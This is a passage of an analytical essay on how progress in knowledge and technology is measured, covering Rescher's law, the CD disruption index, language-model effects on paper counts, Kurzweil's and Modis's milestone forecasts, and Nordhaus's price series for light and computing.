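This rule has the same form as Fechner's law of sensation. Furner (2002), in *Rousseau's law*, quotes a dictionary entry that cites Rescher for a milder rule, that the volume of really important work is the square root of the total. The table applies both rules to a literature that starts with 10,000 papers and doubles every 15 years, or grows tenfold about every 50 years.

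| Year | Papers | Square root | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 4 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 316 | 5 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 6 |
| 150 | 10,000,000 | 3,162 | 7 |

Under the square-root rule, important work still grows exponentially, but takes 30 years to double instead of 15. Under the logarithmic rule, it grows by the same amount every half-century. The review mixes the two rules when it states that doubling knowledge takes four times as much information, which is true of the square-root rule. Under the logarithmic rule, doubling knowledge requires squaring the volume of information, in this case from 10,000 papers to 100 million.

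Even that answer depends on the unit. If one counts the papers in thousands, the starting value is 10, whose logarithm is 1, and the logarithm doubles at only 100,000 papers. Changing the unit adds a constant to every logarithm, so by Stevens's test Rescher's measure is at best an interval scale. It could show that science advanced as much in one half-century as in the next, but not that knowledge had doubled.

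In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt points out that Rescher inferred the logarithm in his law from the observation that the number of first-rate discoveries grows linearly while the resources spent on science grow exponentially. It would therefore be circular to treat the law as evidence that progress is linear. Rescher's argument also depends on how one counts first-rate discoveries. If historians raise their standards as science grows, or if textbooks have room for only a few great discoveries per decade, the count will look linear no matter how much scientists find out.

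Rescher suggested judging a topic's importance by the space it would receive in an ideal treatise, with citation counts as a rough measure. The reviewer objects that authors may cite someone at length to discredit him as a charlatan. An ideal treatise would leave the charlatan out, but only because its writer had already decided what was important.

The law has some independent support. Cotton-Barratt arrived at it from a theoretical model of a field with many different problems, before he knew of Rescher's work. He notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly despite exponentially rising resources. He expects higher returns when a field is new and lower ones when it is nearly exhausted. This partly fits a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted first-rate contributors and found a square-root pattern in young fields and a logarithmic one in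 mature fields. Discoveries that arrive at a steady rate can still bring fast practical progress. If each one cuts the cost of a product by the same percentage, the cost falls exponentially, and Cotton-Barratt suggests that Moore's law may work this way.

### Disruptive papers and patents

Citations offer a way to rate importance without relying on historians' choices. Park, Leahey and Funk (2021), in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, which became a widely discussed *Nature* article in 2023, used a score called the CD index. For each paper or patent, it sorts later works into those that cite it but none of its references (i), those that cite both (j), and those that cite only its references (k). The score is

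CD = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

and runs from −1 to 1. A high score suggests that a work has displaced the earlier research it built on, and a low one that it has drawn attention to that research. Park and his co-authors found that the average score had fallen over the decades for both papers and patents.

The score can also fall because citation habits change. Suppose a paper has i = 6, j = 2 and k = 2, which gives 0.4. If scientists publish more and write longer reference lists, the works this paper cites will collect more citations from unrelated work. Raising k to 12 halves the score to 0.2, although the paper is no less original. The authors anticipated this problem and still found a decline after adjusting k. But *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) challenges the index itself because reference lists have grown several times longer over the past half-century.

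Missing data may matter more. A cited paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1, because j and k are both zero. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that 97% of the papers that scored 1 in one database had no recorded references, although most of the original documents contained some. Such entries become rarer over time, which lowers the average score. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), a defense of the original finding, replied that the critics' own regression, designed to account for these entries, still showed large declines for both papers and patents. It added that the critics' data contained three times as many entries without references as the original data.

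The decline may well be real, but its size depends heavily on how researchers treat incomplete records. It is also a decline in what the average work contributes, and there are far more works than there used to be. If the average paper contributed half as much as before while the number of papers doubled, science as a whole would advance at the same pace.

### Stored data

The capacity to store information has grown much faster than the literature. In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, Martin Hilbert and Priscila López (2011) estimated that the capacity of the world's analogue and digital media grew by 23% a year between 1986 and 2007. It therefore doubled every 3.3 years, which is still far longer than IBM's 11 hours.

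Hilbert and López measured capacity in optimally compressed bits so that wasteful file formats wouldn't inflate the total. But bits measure how long a message has to be, regardless of whether it is true or important. A page of random letters takes more bits to store than a page of a mathematical proof, because the proof contains patterns that allow compression. A million copies of one film also take up a million times as much space as one copy.

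In his reply to Mann, Sandberg suggested counting only unique published text. He joked that, by Sturgeon's law (the adage that 90% of everything is rubbish), a tenth of it might be knowledge. The fraction would not matter as long as it stayed constant. Paper counts could likewise meet his condition that average content stay constant, even if most papers were poor.

### Papers in the age of language models

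For most of the twentieth century, the literature grew mainly because there were more scientists. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study of more than 40,000 researchers whose first papers appeared between 1900 and 1998. After adjusting for co-authorship, it found that individual scientists were not publishing more than their predecessors. Language models, which can draft text and increasingly do the research, may since have raised the output of individual scientists.

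Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They looked for statistical traces of AI-written text in the abstracts and treated an author's first such abstract as the point when that author adopted language models. Compared with similar authors who had not adopted them, adopters increased their output by 36% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences).

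These figures may be too high. According to Contaldi (2026), Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet argue that the method tends to date adoption to busy months, because someone who posts three papers in a month gives the detector three chances to find AI-written text. The method also finds an increase even with placebo adoption dates. Prolific authors may also be keener on the tools. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which covers 1.1 million papers up to September 2024, estimates more AI-modified text in papers whose first authors post preprints more often. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown causation.

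Contaldi counted arXiv submissions instead of using AI detectors. Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8% a year from 2022 to late 2025, in line with the long-term trend. If chatbots made some authors more productive in those years, the effect was too small to show in the totals. AI agents that can carry out long tasks with little supervision came out in late 2025, and between December 2025 and September 2026, submissions outside computer science were 17% above trend. The rise was largest in mathematics, where monthly submissions went from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later.

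Contaldi attributes 67% of the growth in mathematics (on a logarithmic scale) to more authors, 18% to more papers per author and 15% to smaller teams. The average author appeared on 1.27 papers in September 2026, up from 1.11. But data for a single month can understate a rise in individual output. A mathematician who goes from two papers a year to four will usually still post at most one in any given month, but will appear in twice as many months. Contaldi's method counts this as an increase in the number of authors, so the share due to individual productivity could be much larger than 18%.

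The pattern across fields suggests that AI is responsible. In the first nine months of 2026, single-author papers rose by about 70% in both mathematics and condensed-matter physics compared with the same months of 2025. In quantitative biology they rose by 44% even though total output fell. Experimental particle physics, where papers report measurements by large collaborations, showed no shift towards single authors. But Contaldi cannot tell which papers involved AI, so he relies on the timing and the differences between fields. For his own paper, an AI agent retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote a complete draft in under four hours. He thinks this work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

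A paper that takes less work to write need not contain less knowledge, and AI systems also contributed to major mathematical results in 2026. But there are signs that the average knowledge per paper is changing. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for manuscripts written without AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted ones. This suggests that polished writing can now hide weak research. By July 2026, authors who submitted unchecked AI output to arXiv risked a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). In October arXiv also limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Future counts will therefore partly reflect arXiv's rules, although the limit had no visible effect in its first three weeks.

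Contaldi concludes that publication counts in the affected fields from before late 2025 are not comparable with later ones. Mathematics submissions doubled about every ten years on the 2022–2025 trend, but the rise between the two Septembers implies a doubling time of 11 months. Over the next decade, the old rate would bring the monthly total to about 17,000 papers and the new one to about 12 million. Forecasting mathematical knowledge from either number would require knowing how much the average new paper adds, which submission records do not measure.

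## Timing milestones and counting years of progress

Forecasters can avoid choosing a quantity to represent knowledge, such as papers or stored bits, by timing the gaps between major events. If the printing press, the steam engine and the transistor were steps of roughly equal size, and the gaps between such steps keep getting shorter, then progress is accelerating, regardless of how much people knew at the start. The gaps also give a rate, since one step every 50 years is twice as fast as one every 100.

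### Kurzweil's 20,000 years

Kurzweil made the best-known argument of this kind in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He holds that evolution accelerates because each stage produces the tools for the next, and he treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Major changes took tens of millions of years during the Cambrian explosion, when many animal groups first appeared, while fire and the wheel took tens of thousands. A paradigm, in his usage, is a method of solving a problem, such as speeding up computers by shrinking their transistors. It brings exponential growth until its potential runs out, and then another method takes over. Kurzweil estimates that a paradigm shift took a century or two around AD 1000 and a few years by 2001. He calls the frequency of these shifts the "paradigm shift rate" and estimates that it doubles about every ten years.

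From this he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2000. To check the figure, let the rate in 2000 be one year of progress per calendar year. After ten doublings, the rate in 2100 is 1,024. If each decade gets the rate reached at its end, the century's total is

10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

If each decade gets the rate at its start, the total is 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 512) = 10,230 years. A rate that rises continuously gives a figure in between:

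∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10 / ln 2) × (1,024 − 1) ≈ 14,760 years

| Rate applied to each decade | Progress in the 21st century | Calendar time for the first 100 years of progress | Progress in the 20th century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at its start | 10,230 years | 34 years | 10 years |
| Continuously rising | 14,760 years | 30 years | 14 years |
| Rate at its end | 20,460 years | 25 years | 20 years |
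| Kurzweil's figures | about 20,000 years | 25 years | about 25 years |

Kurzweil's first two figures match only the end-of-decade method, which applies the speed reached on the last day of each decade to the whole decade. This makes the total 39% higher than it would be with continuous growth, a small error for a forecast of this kind.

Kurzweil's figure of 25 years of progress for the twentieth century matters more. It is higher than any of the three methods gives because he also believes that the doubling time has been shrinking, so that progress in 1900 was faster than a steady ten-year doubling would imply. With a steady doubling time, 25 years of progress would require a doubling about every 18 years. If that pace continued, the twenty-first century would bring only about 1,260 years of progress. Most of the 20,000 years therefore comes from assuming that the rate now doubles every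 ten years and will keep doing so.

Kurzweil's estimates suggest that the ten-year doubling is recent. If a paradigm shift took three years in 2000 and the time had halved every decade, it would have taken 96 years in 1950 and about 3,000 years in 1900. But he estimates that even in AD 1000 a paradigm shift took only a century or two. The ten-year doubling could therefore have lasted only a few decades before 2000, and the forecast extends it for another ten doublings.

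The unit is also easy to misquote. The Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk, *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes the next 100 years as bringing changes "equivalent to the last 20,000 years". That is a far weaker claim than 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. With a steady ten-year doubling, all progress before 2000 adds up to about 14 years at that rate, and the next decade alone would match it.

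A year of progress "at today's rate" is the amount of change that happened in a year around 2000. If a paradigm shift took three years then, a forecast of 20,000 years of progress would mean nearly 7,000 shifts, with a new one arriving about once a day by 2100. To confirm the forecast, someone would have to judge that a typical day's shift was as large as the move from vacuum tubes to transistors.

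### What lists of milestones can show

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil went beyond his own examples and plotted key events from 15 lists by other people, including lists from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History. The horizontal axis showed how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis showed how long the next one took to arrive, both on logarithmic scales. The points fell close to a straight line.

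The chart was his reply to critics who suspected him of picking events that fit. It is a good reply, since the people who compile encyclopedias and museum displays have no stake in a singularity. But they may still share a bias, because everyone knows recent history in more detail than ancient history, and any list is therefore likely to include more events closer to the present.

The lists are also less independent than they look. Most of them came from the forecaster Theodore Modis, who describes 13 lists with 302 dates in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002). He compiled one himself, influenced by the other twelve, and supplied precise dates for several others. Of the other twelve, only the astronomer Carl Sagan's covers the twentieth century, so the evidence for the period in which Kurzweil's rate doubles every decade comes mainly from Modis's own choices.

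Modis points out a further problem with Sagan's list. The list comes from Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year, so that each second stands for about 475 years. From 4,800 years ago onwards, the entries are 400 to 500 years apart, so Sagan appears to have filled in one for each second. He also gives one entry to the invention of sex and one to a group of events that includes Mayan civilization and the Crusades.

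The straight line is weaker evidence than it looks. On these axes, a 45-degree line means each wait is a fixed fraction of the event's age. The table shows this for some of the 14 milestones in a newer list from *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026). The percentages are calculated from his dates.

| Milestone | Wait until the next one | Wait as a share of its age in 2000 | Wait as a share of its age in 2026 |
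|---|---|---|---|
| Domestication of fire, 700,000 years ago | 400,000 years | 57% | 57% |
| Renaissance, printing press, 1513 | 287 years | 59% | 56% |
| Industrial revolution, 1800 | 103 years | 52% | 46% |
| Modern physics, 1903 | 46 years | 47% | 37% |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor, 1949 | 46 years | 90% | 60% |
| Internet, genome sequencing, 1995 | 28 years | not yet known | 90% |

The writer Kevin Kelly objected in 2006 that a chart like Kurzweil's puts the singularity at whatever date someone draws it. The waits between milestones would shrink towards zero in 2000 on a chart drawn in 2000, and in 2026 on one drawn in 2026. Anyone who picks two or three events from the past century, two or three more from the past thousand years, and so on further back, will get roughly the same line, whatever happened in history.

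The line also describes a different kind of growth from the one Kurzweil used for his 20,000 years. If the wait for the next event is always the same fraction of an event's age, the rate doubles each time the time left before the chart's date halves. That takes 50 years starting a century before the chart's date, and 5 years starting a decade before it. This is hyperbolic growth, with a mathematical singularity on the chart's date. The rate takes ten years to double only when starting 20 years before that date.

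These objections can explain only some of the acceleration. Historians would have to have missed about 8,700 milestones of the same rank for the next milestone to have followed the domestication of fire as quickly as one followed modern physics. Forgetting cannot plausibly explain that many omissions. The lists are good evidence that major changes came much faster in the industrial age than in the Stone Age, but poor evidence of how the pace changed between 1950 and 2000.

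### Modis's logistic curve

Modis reached the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil from much the same data. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, with importance I, then a milestone followed by a wait of ΔT adds complexity

ΔC = I / ΔT

Modis defends the assumption of equal importance by arguing that only the greatest events make the list, and that these are at least comparable. But the formula defines complexity as the reciprocal of the wait, so nobody can observe it independently of the list. Adding the smartphone, dated 2007, to Modis's newer list would cut the wait after the internet from 28 years to 12. Without any change in the internet itself, the complexity credited to it would more than double.

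Modis merged the 13 lists into 28 standard milestones and fitted a logistic and an exponential curve to their complexity values, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. The logistic fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%, but this did not rule out the exponential. The logistic also implied that change had been fastest around 1990 and would now slow down. The exponential made each wait less than half as long as the one before, so it was hyperbolic in calendar time, and all future milestones would arrive within 26 years. Modis considered this absurd and counted it as a second reason to prefer the logistic. But the logistic also had a strange implication, because its symmetry put the universe halfway through its life.

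The peak moves considerably when other data are used. When Modis tried his method on 13 events chosen by another researcher, Richard Coren, the peak fell around 1860. He called the agreement exceptionally good but also fortuitous. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) questions whether a single pattern covers the whole period, and finds that cosmic evolution slowed for a few billion years after the Big Bang.

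The predictions from Modis's exponential and logistic curves can now be checked against events. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, he notes that the exponential predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. The logistic put the next one around 2033. He has since accepted AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023, 15 years after the exponential's first date and 10 years before the logistic's. This counts against the exponential, though Modis decides what qualifies as a milestone and also made the rival logistic forecast.

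Modis's latest logistic fit places the peak of complexity at about now and the next milestone around 2050, or 2050 to 2052 in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025). Yet in the list of 14 milestones, no wait is longer than the one before it, and the last is the shortest. The predicted decline comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which must fall after its peak. Modis reports that the curve explains 98% of the variation, but eight of the 13 complexity values are less than 4% of the largest, so the other five largely determine the shape of a curve with three adjustable parameters.

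The same list provides a rough test of Kurzweil's forecast. In *The Singularity*, an interview from about 2001, he said that the next 25 years would bring four times the progress of the whole twentieth century. Modis's list has three milestones in that century, so Kurzweil's forecast implies twelve more by 2026, but the list has one for that period. Kurzweil would surely have listed more milestones, and without a rule for what counts as one, neither count can show whether he was right.

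### Innovations per head

Longer lists make the result depend less on any single choice. Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, used a published chronology of 7,198 events in science and technology since the end of the Dark Ages. Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, divided the number of events each year by the world's population. He reasoned that if technology could grow without limit, people would have ever more tools to invent with, and innovation per head would rise exponentially. The measured rate instead followed a lopsided bell curve that peaked in 1873. Extrapolating the curve, he predicted that the rate would be below its Dark Ages peak by 2024. He concluded that technology had reached 85% of its economic limit and would reach 95% in 2038.

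World population almost quadrupled during the twentieth century, so it matters a great deal whether innovations are counted per person or in total. Huebner's fitted rate per person peaks in 1873. Multiplying that rate by population gives about 20 innovations a year in 1873 and a peak of about 40 around 1980. The rate per person measures how inventive the average person was, while the total measures how quickly new technology appeared, which is the subject of Kurzweil's claim.

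Huebner anticipated part of this objection. Many people live in poor countries that contribute few entries to such chronologies, so he also counted US patents per American resident. This rate peaked in 1916 and was well below that level in the late twentieth century, despite an upturn in the 1990s. But a patent count depends on patent law and company strategy as well as inventiveness.

Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, calls the list of innovations subjective. Huebner had conceded this, but thought such a list useful if its compilers applied the same criteria throughout. He also noted that it includes 37 space shuttle events, most of them minor improvements on the first mission. Remembering recent events in more detail should raise the latest counts, so it cannot explain the decline Huebner found. The limited space in a book might explain it, as it might explain Rescher's result for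 first-rate discoveries. If the number of entries per decade stays steady, dividing it by a growing population gives a decline even if innovation is speeding up.

The futurist John Smart offered a different explanation in a review of Huebner's paper, quoted in a MetaFilter thread titled *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005). He suggested that innovation started by humans naturally levels off as incomes rise and technology becomes more intelligent, because people whose needs are increasingly met by technology care less about developing it and turn to personal growth. If so, Huebner may have measured a real decline in human inventing, but that would not show that technology is near a limit, because machines could take over more of the work. Huebner himself listed AI among the inventions that might reverse the trend. But if people no longer notice much of the new innovation,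 chronologies cannot be used to confirm that it is accelerating.

### A century in a decade

AI forecasters still count progress in years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to do research would probably bring "a century in a decade". They ask readers to imagine the years 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed. At that speed, astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. They forecast that all the progress one would expect by 2125 at the last century's pace could arrive within ten years. They use "technological progress" very broadly to include scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances, and their examples from the past century range from penicillin to Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

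A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defines a year of progress much more narrowly, as a 1.25% rise in total factor productivity (economic output per combined unit of labour and capital). At that annual rate, productivity grows about 3.5-fold in a century. In the paper's conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade and productivity rises about 50-fold. Since ln 50 / ln 1.0125 ≈ 315, the paper counts this as more than 300 years of progress.

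The model allows for duplicated research and for new ideas becoming harder to find. Even so, a 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade would be enough for a century of progress, and the conservative scenario has a ten-million-fold increase. The result depends on how quickly extra effort loses its value. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a rule where progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. The ten-million-fold increase then raises productivity growth to 19.6% a year, still more than ten times the normal rate. But this calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they accept that including it would make the case less clear.

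The productivity definition avoids the main objections to milestones. Economists calculate productivity from output, labour and capital, so nobody has to decide whether the transistor counts as a separate milestone, and remembering recent years in more detail does not raise the total. The unit is also based on average growth over many decades, whereas Kurzweil's is based on the pace of a single year.

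The broad definition is still open to those objections, and the argument sometimes relies on it. To the worry that slow experiments will hold research back, MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology even if medicine stood still. That may be true of intellectual advances, if someone decides how much each field should count. It is not necessarily true of productivity. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge in another footnote that productivity growth can't be found by averaging progress across sectors, because a sector that becomes more productive can shrink as a share of the economy. A proof of a major conjecture in pure mathematics would be a large intellectual advance but would barely change productivity statistics.

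Surveys have used a similar unit without defining it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become "more than an order of magnitude faster" within five years. The median respondent put the chance that this argument is broadly correct at 41–60%. Two respondents could give the same answer but expect very different futures if one was thinking of scientific discoveries and the other of economic productivity.

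Kurzweil's unit would make a century of progress in a decade much less remarkable. With a steady ten-year doubling, the decade from 2000 to 2010 would have brought as much progress as the whole twentieth century. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that productivity grows at a steady 1.25% a year until AI speeds it up, so they would count the same decade as ten years of progress.

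## Measuring technique by performance, cost and usefulness

Engineers can measure technique without ranking inventions. They can count the transistors on a chip, or work out how many calculations a dollar buys or how much light an hour's wages buy. These measurements should come out roughly the same whoever makes them, unlike a list of milestones.

Such measures are also ratio scales, since a chip can have no transistors and a lamp can give no light. Magee (2007), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls a measure of this kind a functional performance metric and defines it as output divided by input, such as watts per kilogram or bits per second per dollar.

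### The price of light

Most of what people buy today did not exist in 1800, which makes prices hard to compare over long periods. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, the economist William Nordhaus (1994) avoided this problem by following a single service, lighting, back to Babylonian times. His unit was the lumen-hour, the light that a source of one lumen gives in an hour, whether it comes from a candle or an electric bulb.

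He found that traditional price indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 between 1800 and 1992, or by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points a year. An index that follows the prices of candles, fuel and electricity misses the gain when a better lamp gets more light from the same energy.

The same data can make progress look explosive or sluggish, depending on the unit. Our World in Data's *The productivity of labor in producing light* (2018) plots Nordhaus's figures from 1800 to 1992 as lumen-hours per hour of labour. The site's *Hours of work required to produce 1,000 lumen-hours* (2019) plots the reciprocal, starting in 100,000 BCE, so the first measure doubles whenever the second halves. On a linear axis, exponential progress makes the first curve rise ever more steeply and the second flatten out near zero, as if progress were ending.

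### Computing since 1850

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, applied the same approach to 253 computing devices, from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. He defined one unit of computer power as the speed of a person working by hand who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. By 2006, computers were about 2 trillion times as fast as that. A calculation had become 7 trillion times cheaper after inflation, and 73 trillion times cheaper relative to wages. Over the whole period, speed doubled every 3.8 years, while the cost of a calculation halved every 3.6 years after inflation and every 3.4 years relative to wages.

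The trend changed sharply around 1945, which those averages don't show. The table gives Nordhaus's estimates of the continuous rates at which the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell, and the halving times they imply.

| Period | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6% | no clear trend |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
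| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

Kurzweil describes a smoother history, in which computing power doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end. Nordhaus's figures also show it doubling every year by the end of the century, but the doubling time dropped abruptly in the 1940s, lengthened for three decades and then dropped again.

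The early figures are rough. Estimates for the same machine differ by up to a factor of three, and results also depend on the operator. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion added 50 numbers in an average of 75 seconds, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120 seconds. But abacus users with the lowest grade of license were only about 10% faster than someone working by hand. Nordhaus estimates that the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as fast as skilled clerks. If that gain took 90 years, speed doubled every 27 years, but if the estimate is off by a factor of three, the doubling time could be anywhere from 18 to 52 years. The same error would barely change the rates after 1945, when costs fell by a factor of billions.

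According to Nordhaus, computing power has improved faster than any other good or service in the historical record. In the half-century after its introduction, electricity became 6% cheaper a year relative to wages, which halved its price about every 12 years. Computing power became 47% cheaper a year for six decades, which halved its price about every 18 months.

### Sixty-two technologies

Computing has improved unusually fast, but steady exponential improvement is common. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar panels, with each series covering 10 to 39 years. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, but acknowledged that no single number fully measures a technology's performance.

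They then tested several proposed laws by pretending to stand at an earlier date, fitting each law to the data up to then and comparing its forecasts with what happened. The generalised form of Moore's law makes cost fall exponentially with time. A law proposed by Theodore Wright in 1936 ties cost to experience instead, so that it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. With C for cost, t for time and x for cumulative production, the two laws are

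C = C₀e^(−mt) (Moore) and C = C₁x^(−w) (Wright)

Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The two performed similarly because production of most of the technologies also grew roughly exponentially. If x grows at a rate g, Wright's law predicts that cost falls at a constant rate m = wg, which is Moore's law. For example, if production grows by 20% a year and costs fall by 10%, both as continuous rates, then w is 0.5 and every doubling of production cuts the cost by 29%.

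If production stops growing exponentially, Moore's law predicts that costs will keep falling at the same rate, while Wright's law predicts that they will fall more slowly. Few of the 62 technologies had a large drop in output, so the data contain little evidence about such cases. Nagy and colleagues also included only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of data, which probably leaves out many that failed early. The accuracy of the forecasts varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

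### Moore's law in 2025 and 2026

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who went on to co-found Intel, observed that the number of transistors per square inch of chip had doubled every year since the invention of the integrated circuit. He later lowered his forecast, and people now quote doubling times of 18 months or two years. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives 2,300 transistors for the first logic chip in 1971 and 42 million for the Pentium 4 in November 2000, a doubling every 2.05 years, which is closer to the two-year figure.

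The trend is partly a target that the industry sets itself, and meeting it has taken ever more research. According to a National Academies account, the committee that wrote the industry's roadmap shortened the planned doubling time from three years to two in the late 1990s, partly because of competition. If a chip costs the same but holds twice as many transistors, the price per transistor halves, so this change alone increased the expected fall in processing prices from 21% a year to 29%.

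Transistors have since stopped getting cheaper as density rises. Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, reports that the cost of a given area of chip is now rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it. If density rises by 50% and the cost per area by 60%, for example, each transistor becomes about 7% more expensive. Hutcheson, a chip-industry analyst who championed Moore's law for over 40 years, declares it dead because he takes it to be about falling prices creating new demand. Someone who takes it to be about density could say that the same chips still follow it.

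Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, stalled much earlier. A Dell computer that Nordhaus priced in late 2005 ran at 3 gigahertz, and the fastest desktop processors of 2025 reach about 6, which is one doubling in 20 years. Chips have kept increasing the number of calculations they perform per second because designers put many processors side by side, but this helps only with tasks that can be divided up. The price of calculations therefore depends on the task and the type of chip. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than the price of calculations because the algorithms improve too.

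### Many doubling times for one machine

These trends had different doubling times even before they separated. The next table compares the median machine in Nordhaus's data for the 1960s with the median for 2000–2006, about 40 years later, and gives doubling times calculated from his figures.

| Measure | Improvement | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 1,800-fold | 3.7 years |
| Fast memory | 16,000-fold | 2.9 years |
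| Computations per second | 290,000-fold | 2.2 years |
| Computations per dollar | 250-million-fold | 1.4 years |

Computations per dollar grew fastest because the typical machine also became much cheaper as personal computers replaced mainframes. None of these doubling times is more correct than the others. A weather bureau that wants the most powerful machine available cares about speed, while a company buying computers for its staff cares more about price.

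Combining measures can make the doubling time almost as short as one likes. Wikipedia's *Moore's law* compares an Osborne Executive, a portable computer from 1982, with an iPhone from 2007. The phone had about 100 times the clock speed, a tenth of the price and nearly 1/500 of the volume. Over those 25 years, clock speed doubled every 3.8 years, clock speed per dollar every 2.5 years, and clock speed per dollar per litre every 1.3 years. The last measure might matter to a phone designer but not to someone choosing a desktop computer.

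Putting several abilities into one score requires weights, and experts have chosen very different ones. Nordhaus used two older formulas for computer power, one by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation. Moravec's is

(6 + log₂ memory + word length / 2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8)

Word length is the number of binary digits the machine handles at once. For a machine with 32-bit words and a memory of about a million, the numerator is 6 + 20 + 16 = 42. Doubling the memory raises it to 43, so computer power rises by 2.4%. In Knight's formula, as Nordhaus gives it, computer power is multiplied by memory, so doubling memory doubles computer power. If memory doubled every three years and nothing else changed, computer power would grow exponentially by Knight's formula and nearly linearly by Moravec's.

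Modern benchmarks, which time a computer on a set of programs, have the same problem. Most give every program equal weight, however rarely people use it. One standard suite included quantum chromodynamics, a branch of particle physics that Nordhaus doubted families used their computers for. He compared two benchmarks on the same 30 computers from 1998–1999. They ranked the machines very similarly, but performance per dollar rose by 38% a year on one and 24% on the other, or doubling times of 1.8 and 2.9 years. The data covered only eleven months, which is too short to estimate either rate precisely. Even so, the gap also appeared in individual programs such as Excel, and the publishers of the tests could not explain it.

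The choice of weights did not always matter so much. On a set of seven machines, WorldBench, the benchmark that gave 24%, and a third benchmark, SPEC, gave rates of 66% and 67%. Nordhaus also checked whether chaining old and new tests had distorted his long series. He had a computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By Moravec's formula, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion times in the chained series.

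The gap between Nordhaus's figures and official ones is wider. Between 1990 and 2004, the US government's price index for personal computers fell by 29% a year after inflation. His price of computer power fell by 58% a year between 1990 and 2002, so it halved in half the time. He says this is because official statisticians priced components instead of performance, and because a computer had become much more than a calculator. In late 2005 the processor in an $809 Dell cost $218, and the rest of the price covered drives, ports, software and assembly. His own series leaves out such features, along with portability, reliability and internet access, so it measures the price of calculation well but is an incomplete measure of the price of a computer.

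### Claasen's law

A machine that calculates twice as fast is not necessarily twice as useful. Theo Claasen, then chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, proposed in 1999 that usefulness grows only as the logarithm of technology. In a conference paper that year, Claasen (1999), in *High speed*, also questioned whether clock speed was the right measure of a chip's power and what ordinary consumers would gain from endless increases in it. If U is usefulness, T is technology, and a and b are constants, his law is

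U = a + b log₂ T

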